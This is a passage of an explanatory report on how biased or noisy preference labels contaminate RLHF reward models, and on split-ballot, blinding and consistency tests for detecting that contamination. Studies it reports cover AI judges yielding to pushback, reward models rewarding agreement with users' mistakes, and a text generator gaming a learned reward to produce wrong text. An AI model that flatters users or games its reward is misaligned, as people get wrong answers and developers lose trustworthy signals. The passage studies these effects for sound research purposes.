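Contamination can reach the reward model even when it affects only some raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters who work under distressing conditions and may come to prefer emotionally validating answers. If the conditions affect 20% of labels and raise the validating answer's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points in those labels, its chance across all labels rises by 3 points. If the two answers are otherwise equal, the validating one is then chosen 53% of the time instead of 50%, which creates a reward gap of about 0.12.

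A shared bias is different from a lack of independence. Raters who work in the same office may agree for reasons unrelated to the responses. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less precise, but the 3-point shift from the shared bias would remain even if every rater were independent. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the effect in preference data, and most of the evidence on distress comes from content moderators.

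### Swapped choices and flipped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran three experiments on unreliable preferences. The first adapted a test for "choice blindness", in which researchers secretly swap what someone chose and see whether they notice. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data. They explained some of their choices on a separate page that showed only the chosen response. For four pairs, the page instead showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

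Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% apparently went unnoticed. Some raters may have noticed and carried on, since nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. AI coders also sorted the explanations by the response they fitted:

| Rater's explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Fitted the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
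| Fitted the response swapped in | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, raters justified a choice they had not made. This supports Slovic's view that people construct many preferences as they answer. But the swap came after the rater had recorded a label, so it would not have changed any training data, and 91% is not an error rate for labels. The page also hid the other response, which made the swap harder to spot than on a screen showing both.

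In the second experiment, 15 AI judges chose between responses and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told them they had chosen the other response and asked them to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

The judges could still read their earlier reasons. When Wu had them give a verdict without reasons in the first turn, acceptance of false claims rose significantly for four judges, and DeepSeek-R1's rate went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still caught nearly every false claim.

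Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the judge which response it had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The median judge switched in 91.4% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Most labelling pipelines don't include this kind of challenge, so the result matters mainly for developers who show a judge someone else's opinion and then ask it to review its verdict.

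For the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's data after flipping some of the labels at random. One model was DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. The test labels stayed as they were. These are the results for DeBERTa:

| Training labels flipped | Drop in test accuracy | Test pairs on which the model changed its preference |
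|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model ranked about one pair in nine differently, but its accuracy barely changed because nearly as many of these changes corrected errors as introduced them.

Wu also measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. He estimated that contaminating 16.3% of labels would halve the margin for DeBERTa, and 32.6% would halve it for Gemma. These drops are less serious than they sound, partly because random flips should produce similar ones. The formula for random flips multiplies small gaps by about 1 − 2e, so flipping a quarter of the labels should halve them. Halving every score would also leave the model's ranking of responses unchanged.

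Wu also ran a more informative test, which measured how well the reward models chose responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection. The model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. Compared with a random response, selection gained 0.335 points when the labels were clean, and the gain shrank as Wu flipped more of them. It was zero when 50% were flipped, as expected, because the labels then contain no information. Every reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is almost always higher than the highest of four. A developer who watched only those scores would therefore see steady improvement even with half the labels flipped.

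Random flips also raised the correlation between a response's length and its reward, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. The formula predicts that the order of the responses will survive random flips, but it assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. A real model seems to rely more on simple cues such as length when the flips weaken the signal.

Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. That is worrying, because leading instructions should affect close pairs most. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what the model learns. This is true when labels are correct, but under the Bradley–Terry penalty a wrong label on a clear pair should affect the model most. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

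Wu's work is a single preprint, and he notes that reward models in production typically have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more. The flips show what happens when labels are wrong, but they were artificial and not caused by leading instructions or revealed answers. The 16.3% and 32.6% figures are therefore not safe limits for contamination. In the earlier example, a phrase raised an answer's share from 46% to 54%, and that shift of eight labels in a hundred reversed the winner.

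### Patterns that reward models learn from their data

In one experiment, *RRM* (2024) added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to about 10% of the chosen responses in a training set and to none of the rejected ones. The phrase has no bearing on quality, but it appeared only in chosen responses, so a reward model could learn to favor it without contradicting any label. When the researchers then added the phrase at random to new responses, an ordinary reward model's best-of-N picks held up less well than those of a model designed to ignore such patterns.

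Bharadwaj and colleagues found that lists and jargon were somewhat more common in the chosen responses of the Skywork dataset, and tested what reward models trained on it had learned. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to strengthen one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten by the same model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

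Four reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The models' strongest preference was for structured answers, at 89.5%, but people liked those about as much, so a strong preference alone doesn't show that a reward model is biased.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of pairs. A feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. This fits the idea that reward models exaggerate mild patterns in their data, but does not prove it. The models began as general language models and may have had some of these preferences before they were trained on any labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model on the same data with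 the imbalance removed, which would have been a more direct test.

They retrained the models with 500 to 1,000 extra examples per feature. To make each example, they took a pair in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response, and kept the original choice as the winner. These pairs lower d in the formula because the feature appears only in the losing response. Retraining reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

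| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. The models had liked structure about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so the extra data may have corrected biases that weren't there. (For vagueness, the three human judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expertise.)

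In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model on the same dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The model chose the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style. When the incorrect answer was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy fell to 42.4%, which is worse than chance and isn't apparent from the overall accuracy of 66.9%.

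Their remedy keeps the data but changes how much each pair counts. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would affect the model's errors on different parts of RM-Bench. They then chose weights that should reduce its reliance on style, reversed the labels of about 5% of pairs, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hardest pairs but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easiest, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

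Developers can't treat every preference for length as a fault. Some safety questions in RM-Bench sound risky but should be answered, so the correct response is a full explanation and the incorrect one is often a short refusal. As a side effect, accuracy on the easiest of these pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, so the gain could be smaller for other kinds of stylistic bias.

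### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A reward gap of 0.12 changes the predicted probability of a rater's choice by only three percentage points, but it can have a larger effect on the finished model. In idealized RLHF, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the reward gap and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A gap of 0.12 raises the odds by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triples them when λ is 0.1.

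In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They assume unlimited labels and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Agreeing with the user then earns a higher average reward than correcting them if and only if the average score gap implied by raters' choices favours agreement.

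Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction. Suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the time, which implies a reward gap of +0.41 each, and the tenth wins 1% of the time, which implies a gap of −4.60. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average gap is −0.09. Gentle training would slightly reduce agreement, while best-of-N selection would make it more common, because each of the nine scores higher than the correction.

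Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the responses endorsing the mistake received a higher average reward. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N selection made agreement with the user's mistake more common on those questions and less common on the others.

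The researchers didn't trace these rewards to particular labels. Raters may sincerely like being agreed with, in which case the labelling design didn't cause them. But a leading instruction that praised "supportive" answers would have the same effect on the reward, and optimisation would amplify that effect in the same way.

### Why held-out accuracy misses contamination

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, which they set aside before training. If these labels come from the same raters, instructions and display as the training labels, they contain the same bias, and a model that has learned the bias scores higher on the test.

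Suppose every pair has one concise answer and one long one, and the better answer's true reward is always higher by 0.4. The concise answer is better in half the pairs, and a leading instruction adds 0.8 to its score. One reward model has learned the biased score, r + dz, so it always picks the concise answer. Another has learned the true reward, r, and always picks the better answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy on labels from the leading instruction | Accuracy on labels from a neutral one |
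|---|---|---|
| Learned the push | 68.4% | 50.0% |
| Learned the true reward | 58.5% | 59.9% |

The contaminated model scores ten points higher than the uncontaminated one on held-out labels collected with the leading instruction, but it does no better than chance on neutral labels. A developer who used the held-out score to choose between the two models would pick the wrong one. The evaluation is circular, much as it is when an AI judge's score rises because raters saw its suggestions.

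Contamination can make a reward model look better than it is on held-out labels, but random errors in those labels tend to make it look worse. If one label in ten flips, a model that would have been right 70% of the time scores 66%.

Checking the predicted probabilities has the same weakness. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model's predictions closely matched how often raters made each choice in held-out data. A model that had learned r + dz would pass that test too, because it predicts contaminated choices correctly.

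*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) gives an extreme example of a learned reward that did well on held-out data but gave high scores to wrong text. The reward was 99.9% accurate on test data from the same source as its training data. When researchers trained a text generator to maximise it, the generator learned to produce a high-scoring pattern, and 92.8% of the texts with that pattern were wrong. In a separate translation experiment, the learned reward gave higher scores to translations that contained an ellipsis, and the share of such translations rose to more than three-quarters during training.

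## Testing for contaminated labels

Held-out labels can't reveal a bias that they share with the training labels, so a developer has to collect some labels in a different way. Survey researchers use a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign people to different versions of the instructions or display and have everyone judge the same items. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version.

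### Running a split-ballot experiment

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the remark about "padding" changes verdicts on pairs like the two answers about autumn leaves. The test has six steps:

1. Choose pairs in which one answer is concise and the other detailed. Use the same pairs in both versions, and put the concise answer first half the time.
2. Write two sets of instructions that differ only in the remark.
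3. Assign each rater at random to one version for the whole test. A rater who saw both might guess its purpose.
4. Before collecting any labels, write down the outcome (here, the share of labels that favour the concise answer), how to count ties and which raters to exclude.
5. Collect the labels and subtract the neutral version's share from the leading version's.
6. Calculate the margin of error in a way that allows for clustering by rater and by item.

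The fourth step guards against chance findings. A developer who checks 20 unrelated features of the responses after seeing the labels has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference, even if the remark has no effect. De Quidt and colleagues posted a plan online before launching each of their experiments on what participants think researchers want.

Labels from one rater resemble each other, so twenty choices by someone who always likes short answers are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. Labels also cluster by item, since a remark about padding might matter a lot for essays and not at all for arithmetic. Using the same items in both versions removes differences in the items' general appeal, but a test with only a few items could still give a misleading average.

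The developer should also compare how many raters drop out of each version. If impatient people quit when given the longer instructions, the two groups are no longer alike. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, fewer than 2% of participants dropped out on average, and the rate did not differ between versions.

If two versions of a question produce different labels, the version matters, but the difference doesn't show which version is right. Both versions must also state the same criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a matching pair. They reject a pair that asks whether a response is accurate in one question and "accurate and complete" in the other, because completeness is a new criterion. Some of their accepted pairs are debatable. For example, they treat "harmfulness" and "how dangerous" as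 equivalent, but a cruel insult can be harmful without being dangerous.

### How many labels the test needs

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected shares under the two versions, the number of independent labels needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the expected size, known as its power. For a move from 50% to 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 labels per version. The eight-point move from 62% to 70% in the earlier example needs about 550 per version, and a move from 50% to 52% needs about 9,800.

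These figures assume that each label comes from a different rater. If each rater gives *m* labels, and the correlation between labels from the same rater is ρ, the developer has to multiply the total by the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula for raters who work for the same vendor or in the same region, but it applies equally to labels that share a rater. With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, which almost doubles the number of labels needed.

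| Labels per rater | Design effect | Labels per version | Raters per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,870 | 374 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 3,040 | 152 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 9,280 | 93 |

At this correlation, each version needs at least about 78 raters, however many labels each rater gives. The correlation has to come from a pilot or earlier data. The requirement can be higher still if the wording affects items differently.

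A null result needs the same care. With 1,560 independent labels per version, the margin of error on the difference between versions is about 3.5 percentage points. If the observed difference is one point, the true difference could plausibly be from −2.5 to +4.5 points. The developer can rule out a large effect, but not one big enough to reverse a close contest.

An AI judge can assess every item under both versions, which removes differences between raters from the comparison.

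### A test for each source of bias

The same logic applies to revealed answers and comparison sets, but each needs its own change to the task.

| Suspected source | Test | Sign of contamination | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wording | Mirror the wording | The verdict follows the wording | Misread negatives, or a changed criterion |
| A suggestion or reference | Remove it for one group | Labels match it more often when raters can see it | It reminded raters of something real |
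| Trust in a suggestion | Show a deliberately wrong one | Errors rise above the unaided rate | Confusion about the task |
| A third response | Replace it and keep the other two | The preference between those two changes | Random variation, or changed positions |
| The mix of opponents | Re-weight them | Systems change places | Too few votes, or different prompts |

One way to mirror the wording is to reverse the question, as Hwang and colleagues did with AI judges. The developer asks one group which response is better and another which is worse. If ties aren't allowed and 62% of the first group pick the concise answer as better, then 62% of the second group should pick the detailed answer as worse, and 38% the concise one, if the two groups' judgments are consistent.

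If 46% instead pick the concise answer as worse, either the question has changed some verdicts or some raters have missed the word "worse". The developer can avoid that misreading by keeping the question the same and reversing the hint, so that one group reads praise for brevity and another reads praise for detail.

To test how a suggestion affects labels, a control group can label the same items without it, as in Schroeder and colleagues' study. Experts can then judge the items on which the two groups differ, without knowing which label came from which group, to find out whether the suggestion helped or misled raters.

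Testing raters with deliberately wrong suggestions requires items with a known answer. Suppose raters make errors on 20% of items without help, 10% with a correct suggestion and 45% with a wrong one. A wrong suggestion then adds 25 percentage points of error. If the real system's suggestions are wrong on one item in 20, raters who see them will make errors on about 12% of items, which is still fewer than without help. The organisers should keep labels from this test out of the training data and tell raters about the false suggestions afterwards.

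To test whether a third response changes how raters order A and B, raters should rank all three. If they only pick a favourite, a changed preference between A and B can look the same as a split vote. One group should see the set again with a new third response, and another should see the original set again. If A and B change places in 8% of the repeated sets and 11% of the sets with a new third response, only the extra three points can come from the replacement.

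The developer can re-weight opponents without collecting new labels, either by giving each opponent equal weight or by leaving out one opponent at a time and refitting the scores. Repeating the calculation on random samples of the votes shows how much the ranking moves by chance.

### Signalling the wanted answer in both directions

Raters may also infer what organisers want from cues that nobody thought to test. De Quidt and colleagues deal with such cues by adding an explicit one. They told some participants that they expected people given these instructions to invest more than they normally would, and told others that they expected people to invest less. A stronger version began "You will do us a favor if you" and named the wanted behaviour.

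Suppose 66% of raters choose concise answers when told that the organisers expect this, and 60% do when told that the organisers expect the opposite. Without either statement, the share should fall between 60% and 66%, apart from sampling error. These results would support the claim that most raters prefer concise answers, but not the claim that exactly 65% do.

This reasoning assumes that people do not, on average, do the opposite of what the researchers want, and that the open signal is at least as informative as any hidden cue.

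Across seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, the gap between the two weak signals averaged 0.13 standard deviations, ranging from nearly zero for unpaid effort to 0.29 for the second player in a trust game. The gap between the two strong signals averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. When a choice between two responses is evenly split, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the averages would correspond to gaps of 6.5 and 30 points. This conversion gives only a sense of scale, because the tasks were economic games, investment choices and repeated key presses, not preference labeling.

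The researchers checked the first assumption by having people play a game without a signal and then again with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved in the opposite direction. The researchers could not test the second assumption directly, so they compared their signals with five earlier experiments on giving money away, most of which had varied participants' anonymity. Those changes reduced giving by about 21% on average. The weak signals produced a 17% difference and the strong ones 42%, so a weak signal may not have as large an effect as every hidden cue.

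The method can also test a comparison between two groups. In the key-pressing task, the researchers compared paid participants steered towards low effort with unpaid participants steered towards high effort, and then reversed the signals. With weak signals, pay raised effort by an estimated 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations. With strong signals, the range widened to 0.23 to 1.21, but pay still increased effort.

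In a nationally representative US sample, attentive participants responded more to the signals than inattentive ones, so professional raters might respond more than the average participant did. Project teams can test this with little extra work by repeating a few comparisons at the end of a session with a signal added, since repeating tasks with the same participants gave similar results to using separate groups. However, raters may remember their earlier choices and stick to them. The test also measures only the wish to give organisers what they want, not the effects of anchoring or of questions that presuppose their answers.

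### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether each rater's judgements are consistent with one another. Temporal consistency means rating the same item similarly on different occasions. Framing consistency means rating an item similarly when its wording changes but its meaning does not. Order consistency means keeping the same preference when two responses swap places. Cross-item consistency means taking a coherent position on different items that involve the same value.

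They looked for temporal inconsistency in PRISM, the dataset in which people rated several chatbot answers on one screen. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. They judged that 25 cases reflected no real opinion, 14 a preference formed on the spot, 4 a mistake such as not reading the answer, and 1 a real but unsettled view.

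These proportions describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they are not rates for PRISM as a whole. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The researchers matched the prompt, answer and model, but not the other answers on the screen. A rater might reasonably give the same greeting 50 beside a better greeting and 100 beside a broken one, so some of the gaps could be context effects.

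To study framing, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

Two of these pairs show why inconsistency alone does not identify leading wording:

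| Pair | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in software | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on the software pair and the reactor pair. On the software pair, their differences nearly cancelled out, as random errors would. On the reactor pair, they mostly went in one direction, as they should if a leading phrase caused them. But the reactor prompts may also differ in meaning, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown. The test also changed the material people judged, not their instructions.

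The checks can also miss a consistent bias, which is just as serious. A rater who reads the remark about padding before every comparison may consistently penalise long answers and still pass all four checks. A rater who always interprets "helpful" as "informative" may pass them too. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to find these differences in interpretation.

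### Whom a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points, but their appendix supports smaller figures for the filter itself. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points.

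In simulations that drew five raters at a time, 17 of the 150 classifications (11.3%) changed when the researchers used only the more consistent raters. Another 11 changed when they used only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together. Many of the prompts were borderline by design, and classifications near the cut-off of 50 reverse easily. The researchers do not report how many would have changed if they had dropped a random half of the raters.

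This filter may count careful judgment as error because of how it measures inconsistency. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm. Someone who rates four self-harm prompts 10, 40, 60 and 90 may be distinguishing carefully between mild and severe requests, while someone who rates them 85, 90, 95 and 100 may be reacting to the topic. If both people's ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the filter counts the first person as less consistent.

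The less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. The filter therefore removes many lenient raters, whether or not they made more mistakes.

Filtering out inconsistent raters does not seem to remove a particular demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits were poor predictors of inconsistency. Li and colleagues found that such traits were somewhat related to the ratings themselves. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But together, the traits they selected explained only about 2% of the variation.

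To tell leniency from carelessness, a developer can use exact repeats to find inconsistent raters, then use the remaining items to see how those raters judge. If they rank prompts in much the same order as everyone else but give lower scores, they are probably lenient. If their order is close to random, removing them is easier to justify.

### Agreement that comes from a shared cue

Agreement between raters has the same weakness as consistency within one rater. Suppose every pair has a concise answer and a detailed one of equal quality, and each rater independently picks the concise one with probability *p*. Two raters agree with probability:

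p² + (1 − p)²

Without a leading phrase, *p* is 50% and so is agreement. If a leading phrase raises *p* to 90%, agreement rises to 82%, although the raters have learned nothing about quality.

Correcting for chance agreement may not reveal this. If the concise answer appears first half the time, each rater picks the first answer half the time, and chance agreement is 50%. Cohen's kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64, which looks respectable. If the developer records each choice as "concise" or "detailed", chance agreement is 82% and kappa is zero. This second result shows that the raters share only a preference for concise answers, but not whether the instructions caused it.

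### What an existing dataset can show

A dataset collected under one set of instructions cannot show how raters would have chosen under another. If concise answers have a fitted advantage of 0.8, that advantage could come entirely from users' preference for concision, entirely from the instructions, or from any combination of the two, and each explanation fits the labels equally well.

Developers can use labelling records to detect or correct other biases. If the software randomised the order of responses and recorded it, the developer can measure the preference for the first response. The developer can also check repeated pairs for contradictory labels, and re-weight the labels using a record of which responses each one was compared with.

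The developer can also relabel a sample of the old pairs under neutral instructions. If the original share is known almost exactly, detecting a five-point difference takes about 780 independent new labels, half the number needed for each version of a new experiment. But labels are not randomly assigned to the old and neutral instructions in this comparison, and the new raters may come from a different supplier or tastes may have changed. A split-ballot experiment that also repeats the old instructions therefore isolates the effect of the instructions better.

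Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using metadata to look for another hidden influence on raters' choices, distressing work. Datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater identities, but rarely breaks, workload or earlier assignments. The researchers suggest estimating a rater's recent exposure from the share of recent prompts that were sensitive, and session length from the timestamps. They would then look for gradual drift within sessions and sudden changes around events such as a guideline update.

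Their hypothesis would gain support if the drift followed exposure and remained after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes. Stable labels, or drift explained by those factors, would count against it. The researchers have proposed this test but have no results yet. The paper's detailed protocol tests the emotional style of models' responses, and they acknowledge that it cannot establish whether raters' distress caused that style.

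The same approach could test a change in instructions. If concise answers start winning more often on the day a remark about padding enters the guidelines, the remark may be the cause. A new model that writes better short answers could produce the same increase if it was introduced that day. Comparing only pairs from models present both before and after the change would help separate the two explanations, as would giving some raters the new guidelines later.

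The metadata is more informative if software assigned prompts at random. Chance then decided which raters had just seen a run of distressing prompts, so comparing their next choices with those of other raters comes close to an experiment. If raters picked their own tasks, those who chose distressing prompts may already have differed from the others.

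## Design practices that reduce contamination

Removing bias when designing a labelling task is cheaper than detecting it with a later test, when the organisers may already have paid for thousands of bad labels. Researchers have tried only some of the practices below on preference labels, and the rest come from other fields.

| Practice | What it guards against | Tested on preference labels? |
|---|---|---|
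| Neutral wording | Presupposed answers and loaded remarks | Partly: AI judges rating single texts |
| Balanced examples | Accidental patterns that raters copy | Borrowed: people writing test questions |
| Pilot interviews | Different readings of one question | Borrowed: surveys and image labelling |
| Several equivalent wordings | Dependence on one phrase | Borrowed: opinion surveys |
| Hidden sources and hypotheses | Trust in a brand, or a wish to please | Borrowed: clinical trials |
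| A judgement before any help | Anchoring on a reference or suggestion | Borrowed: forensic science |
| An unassisted sample | Inflated agreement with an AI | Borrowed: people classifying text |
| Random order | A preference for one position | Yes: AI judges |
| Balanced length and source | Confusing style with quality | Yes: reward models |
| Ties and "both bad" | Forced choices | Partly: how often people and AI judges use them |
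| Scores for single responses | Contrast between two responses | Yes: people and AI judges |
| Opponents fixed in advance | Skewed win rates | Yes: AI judges |

### Clear wording without a push

Neutral wording takes almost no effort, but an organiser who deletes every loaded remark may also delete guidance and leave the instructions vague. Raters then fall back on their own idea of "helpful". Raters in Röttger's control group, who were given a one-sentence definition of hate speech, similarly seem to have relied on their own idea of it.

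Vague instructions make a project more expensive because they increase the number of labels it needs. If a clear instruction gives the better response 70% of the votes, about 47 independent labels are enough to distinguish the result from an even split. If a vague instruction lowers that share to 60%, the organisers need about 194. Both figures use the same error rates as the split-ballot calculation. Extra labels can make up for vagueness, but not for a leading remark. Replacing a leading remark with a rule is usually better than deleting it, because a rule avoids both vagueness and leading the labellers.

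Too many rules also cause problems. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, a position paper from Amazon, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that guidelines that are hard to remember can slow raters down and lower their agreement. They also show that even a simple question can need rules, since a rater who is asked "Is there a dog in this image?" may wonder whether to count a toy dog or a dog that is half out of the picture.

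They recommend a three-stage process from earlier labelling research to find out which rules are needed. Workers first flag ambiguous items. A few of those items, with labels, then go into the instructions as examples before the main labelling begins.

Pilot interviews can show how raters interpret "Which response is more helpful?" The interviewer asks raters to put the question in their own words and describe the user they have in mind. Asking only why they chose a response is less reliable, because raters in Wu's experiment sometimes justified choices they had never made. Interviews are cheap, but a small number can miss unusual readings. If one rater in ten misunderstands the question, the chance of interviewing at least one such rater is 65% with ten interviews and 88% with twenty.

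Adding examples to the instructions creates the copying problem that Parmar and colleagues found. Balancing length, confidence and formatting completely would take eight examples, one for each combination, and each further feature would double the number. The organisers' remedy is to show each rater a random selection from a larger pool, which keeps the instructions short.

Organisers can also randomly assign raters to several equivalent wordings, as Bloem and Rahman recommend for surveys. If a response gets 58%, 61% and 67% of the votes under three wordings, the organisers can publish the 62% average and the range. They have to store the wording used with each label. The method fails if all the wordings share the same loaded assumption.

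### Hiding the source and the hypothesis

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) examined how knowing which treatment a patient received affects the people judging the result. It covered 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

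The researchers compared odds ratios, which divide the odds of failure with the treatment by the odds without it. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). For example, if blinded assessors saw failure in half of each group, a ratio of 0.64 would correspond to unblinded assessors seeing failure in 39% of treated patients and 50% of the others.

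Unblinded assessors were more lenient than blinded assessors, especially with patients who had received the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures in the treatment groups and 18% fewer in the control groups.

In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two kinds of assessor typically agreed on 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the assessors' estimates of the treatment's effect. A check on agreement alone could easily miss a bias that depends on so few judgements.

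A larger study found no such effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials on the same medical question. For subjective outcomes judged by observers, the ratio of estimated effects was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). Moustgaard and colleagues concluded that blinding may matter less than people think, or that other differences between the trials may have hidden its effect. They still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

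The comparisons within trials are more convincing because both assessors judged the same patients, though trials that use two kinds of assessor may be unusual. The size of the effect is less certain. Hróbjartsson and colleagues could match the two assessments of each patient in 12 trials, where the ratio was 0.76. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues combined three reviews of such comparisons, covering 83 trials, in *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) and found a ratio of 0.86. They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

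None of these ratios is an estimate for preference labels, where the bias may be smaller because a surgeon who hopes that a new operation works has more at stake than a rater who recognises a chatbot's name. Pitre and colleagues note that blinding a clinical trial takes significant resources and is sometimes impossible. Removing a name from a labelling screen takes a few minutes, so even a small bias would justify doing it.

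The software should also shuffle which model appears as A and which as B. Otherwise, as Elangovan and colleagues point out, raters can learn that A is always the same model.

Raters can sometimes identify the source of a response even when its name is hidden. Hróbjartsson's team excluded trials in which assessors could work out the treatment, such as those where ceramic material from the treatment was visible on an X-ray. Raters may likewise recognise a chatbot if its response names its developer or has a distinctive layout. Organisers can ask raters to guess the source after a session. If there are two models and raters guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Removing all formatting would hide more, but raters would no longer be judging what users see.

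Organisers can hide the hypothesis without deceiving anyone. They can tell raters that their choices will help to train and evaluate an AI, but not which model they hope will win.

### Recording a judgement before showing help

Forensic examiners have a similar problem with reference material. The FBI once wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official review found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. *Biased and Biasing* describes how the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly in response to that finding.

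In linear sequential unmasking, forensic examiners study the crime-scene evidence and record what they see before they look at anything from a suspect. *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* describes such a procedure, which adapts easily to preference labeling.

| Step | Fingerprint examiner | Preference rater |
|---|---|---|
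| 1 | Sees only the print from the scene | Sees only the prompt and the two responses |
| 2 | Marks its features and records whether it is usable | Records a choice |
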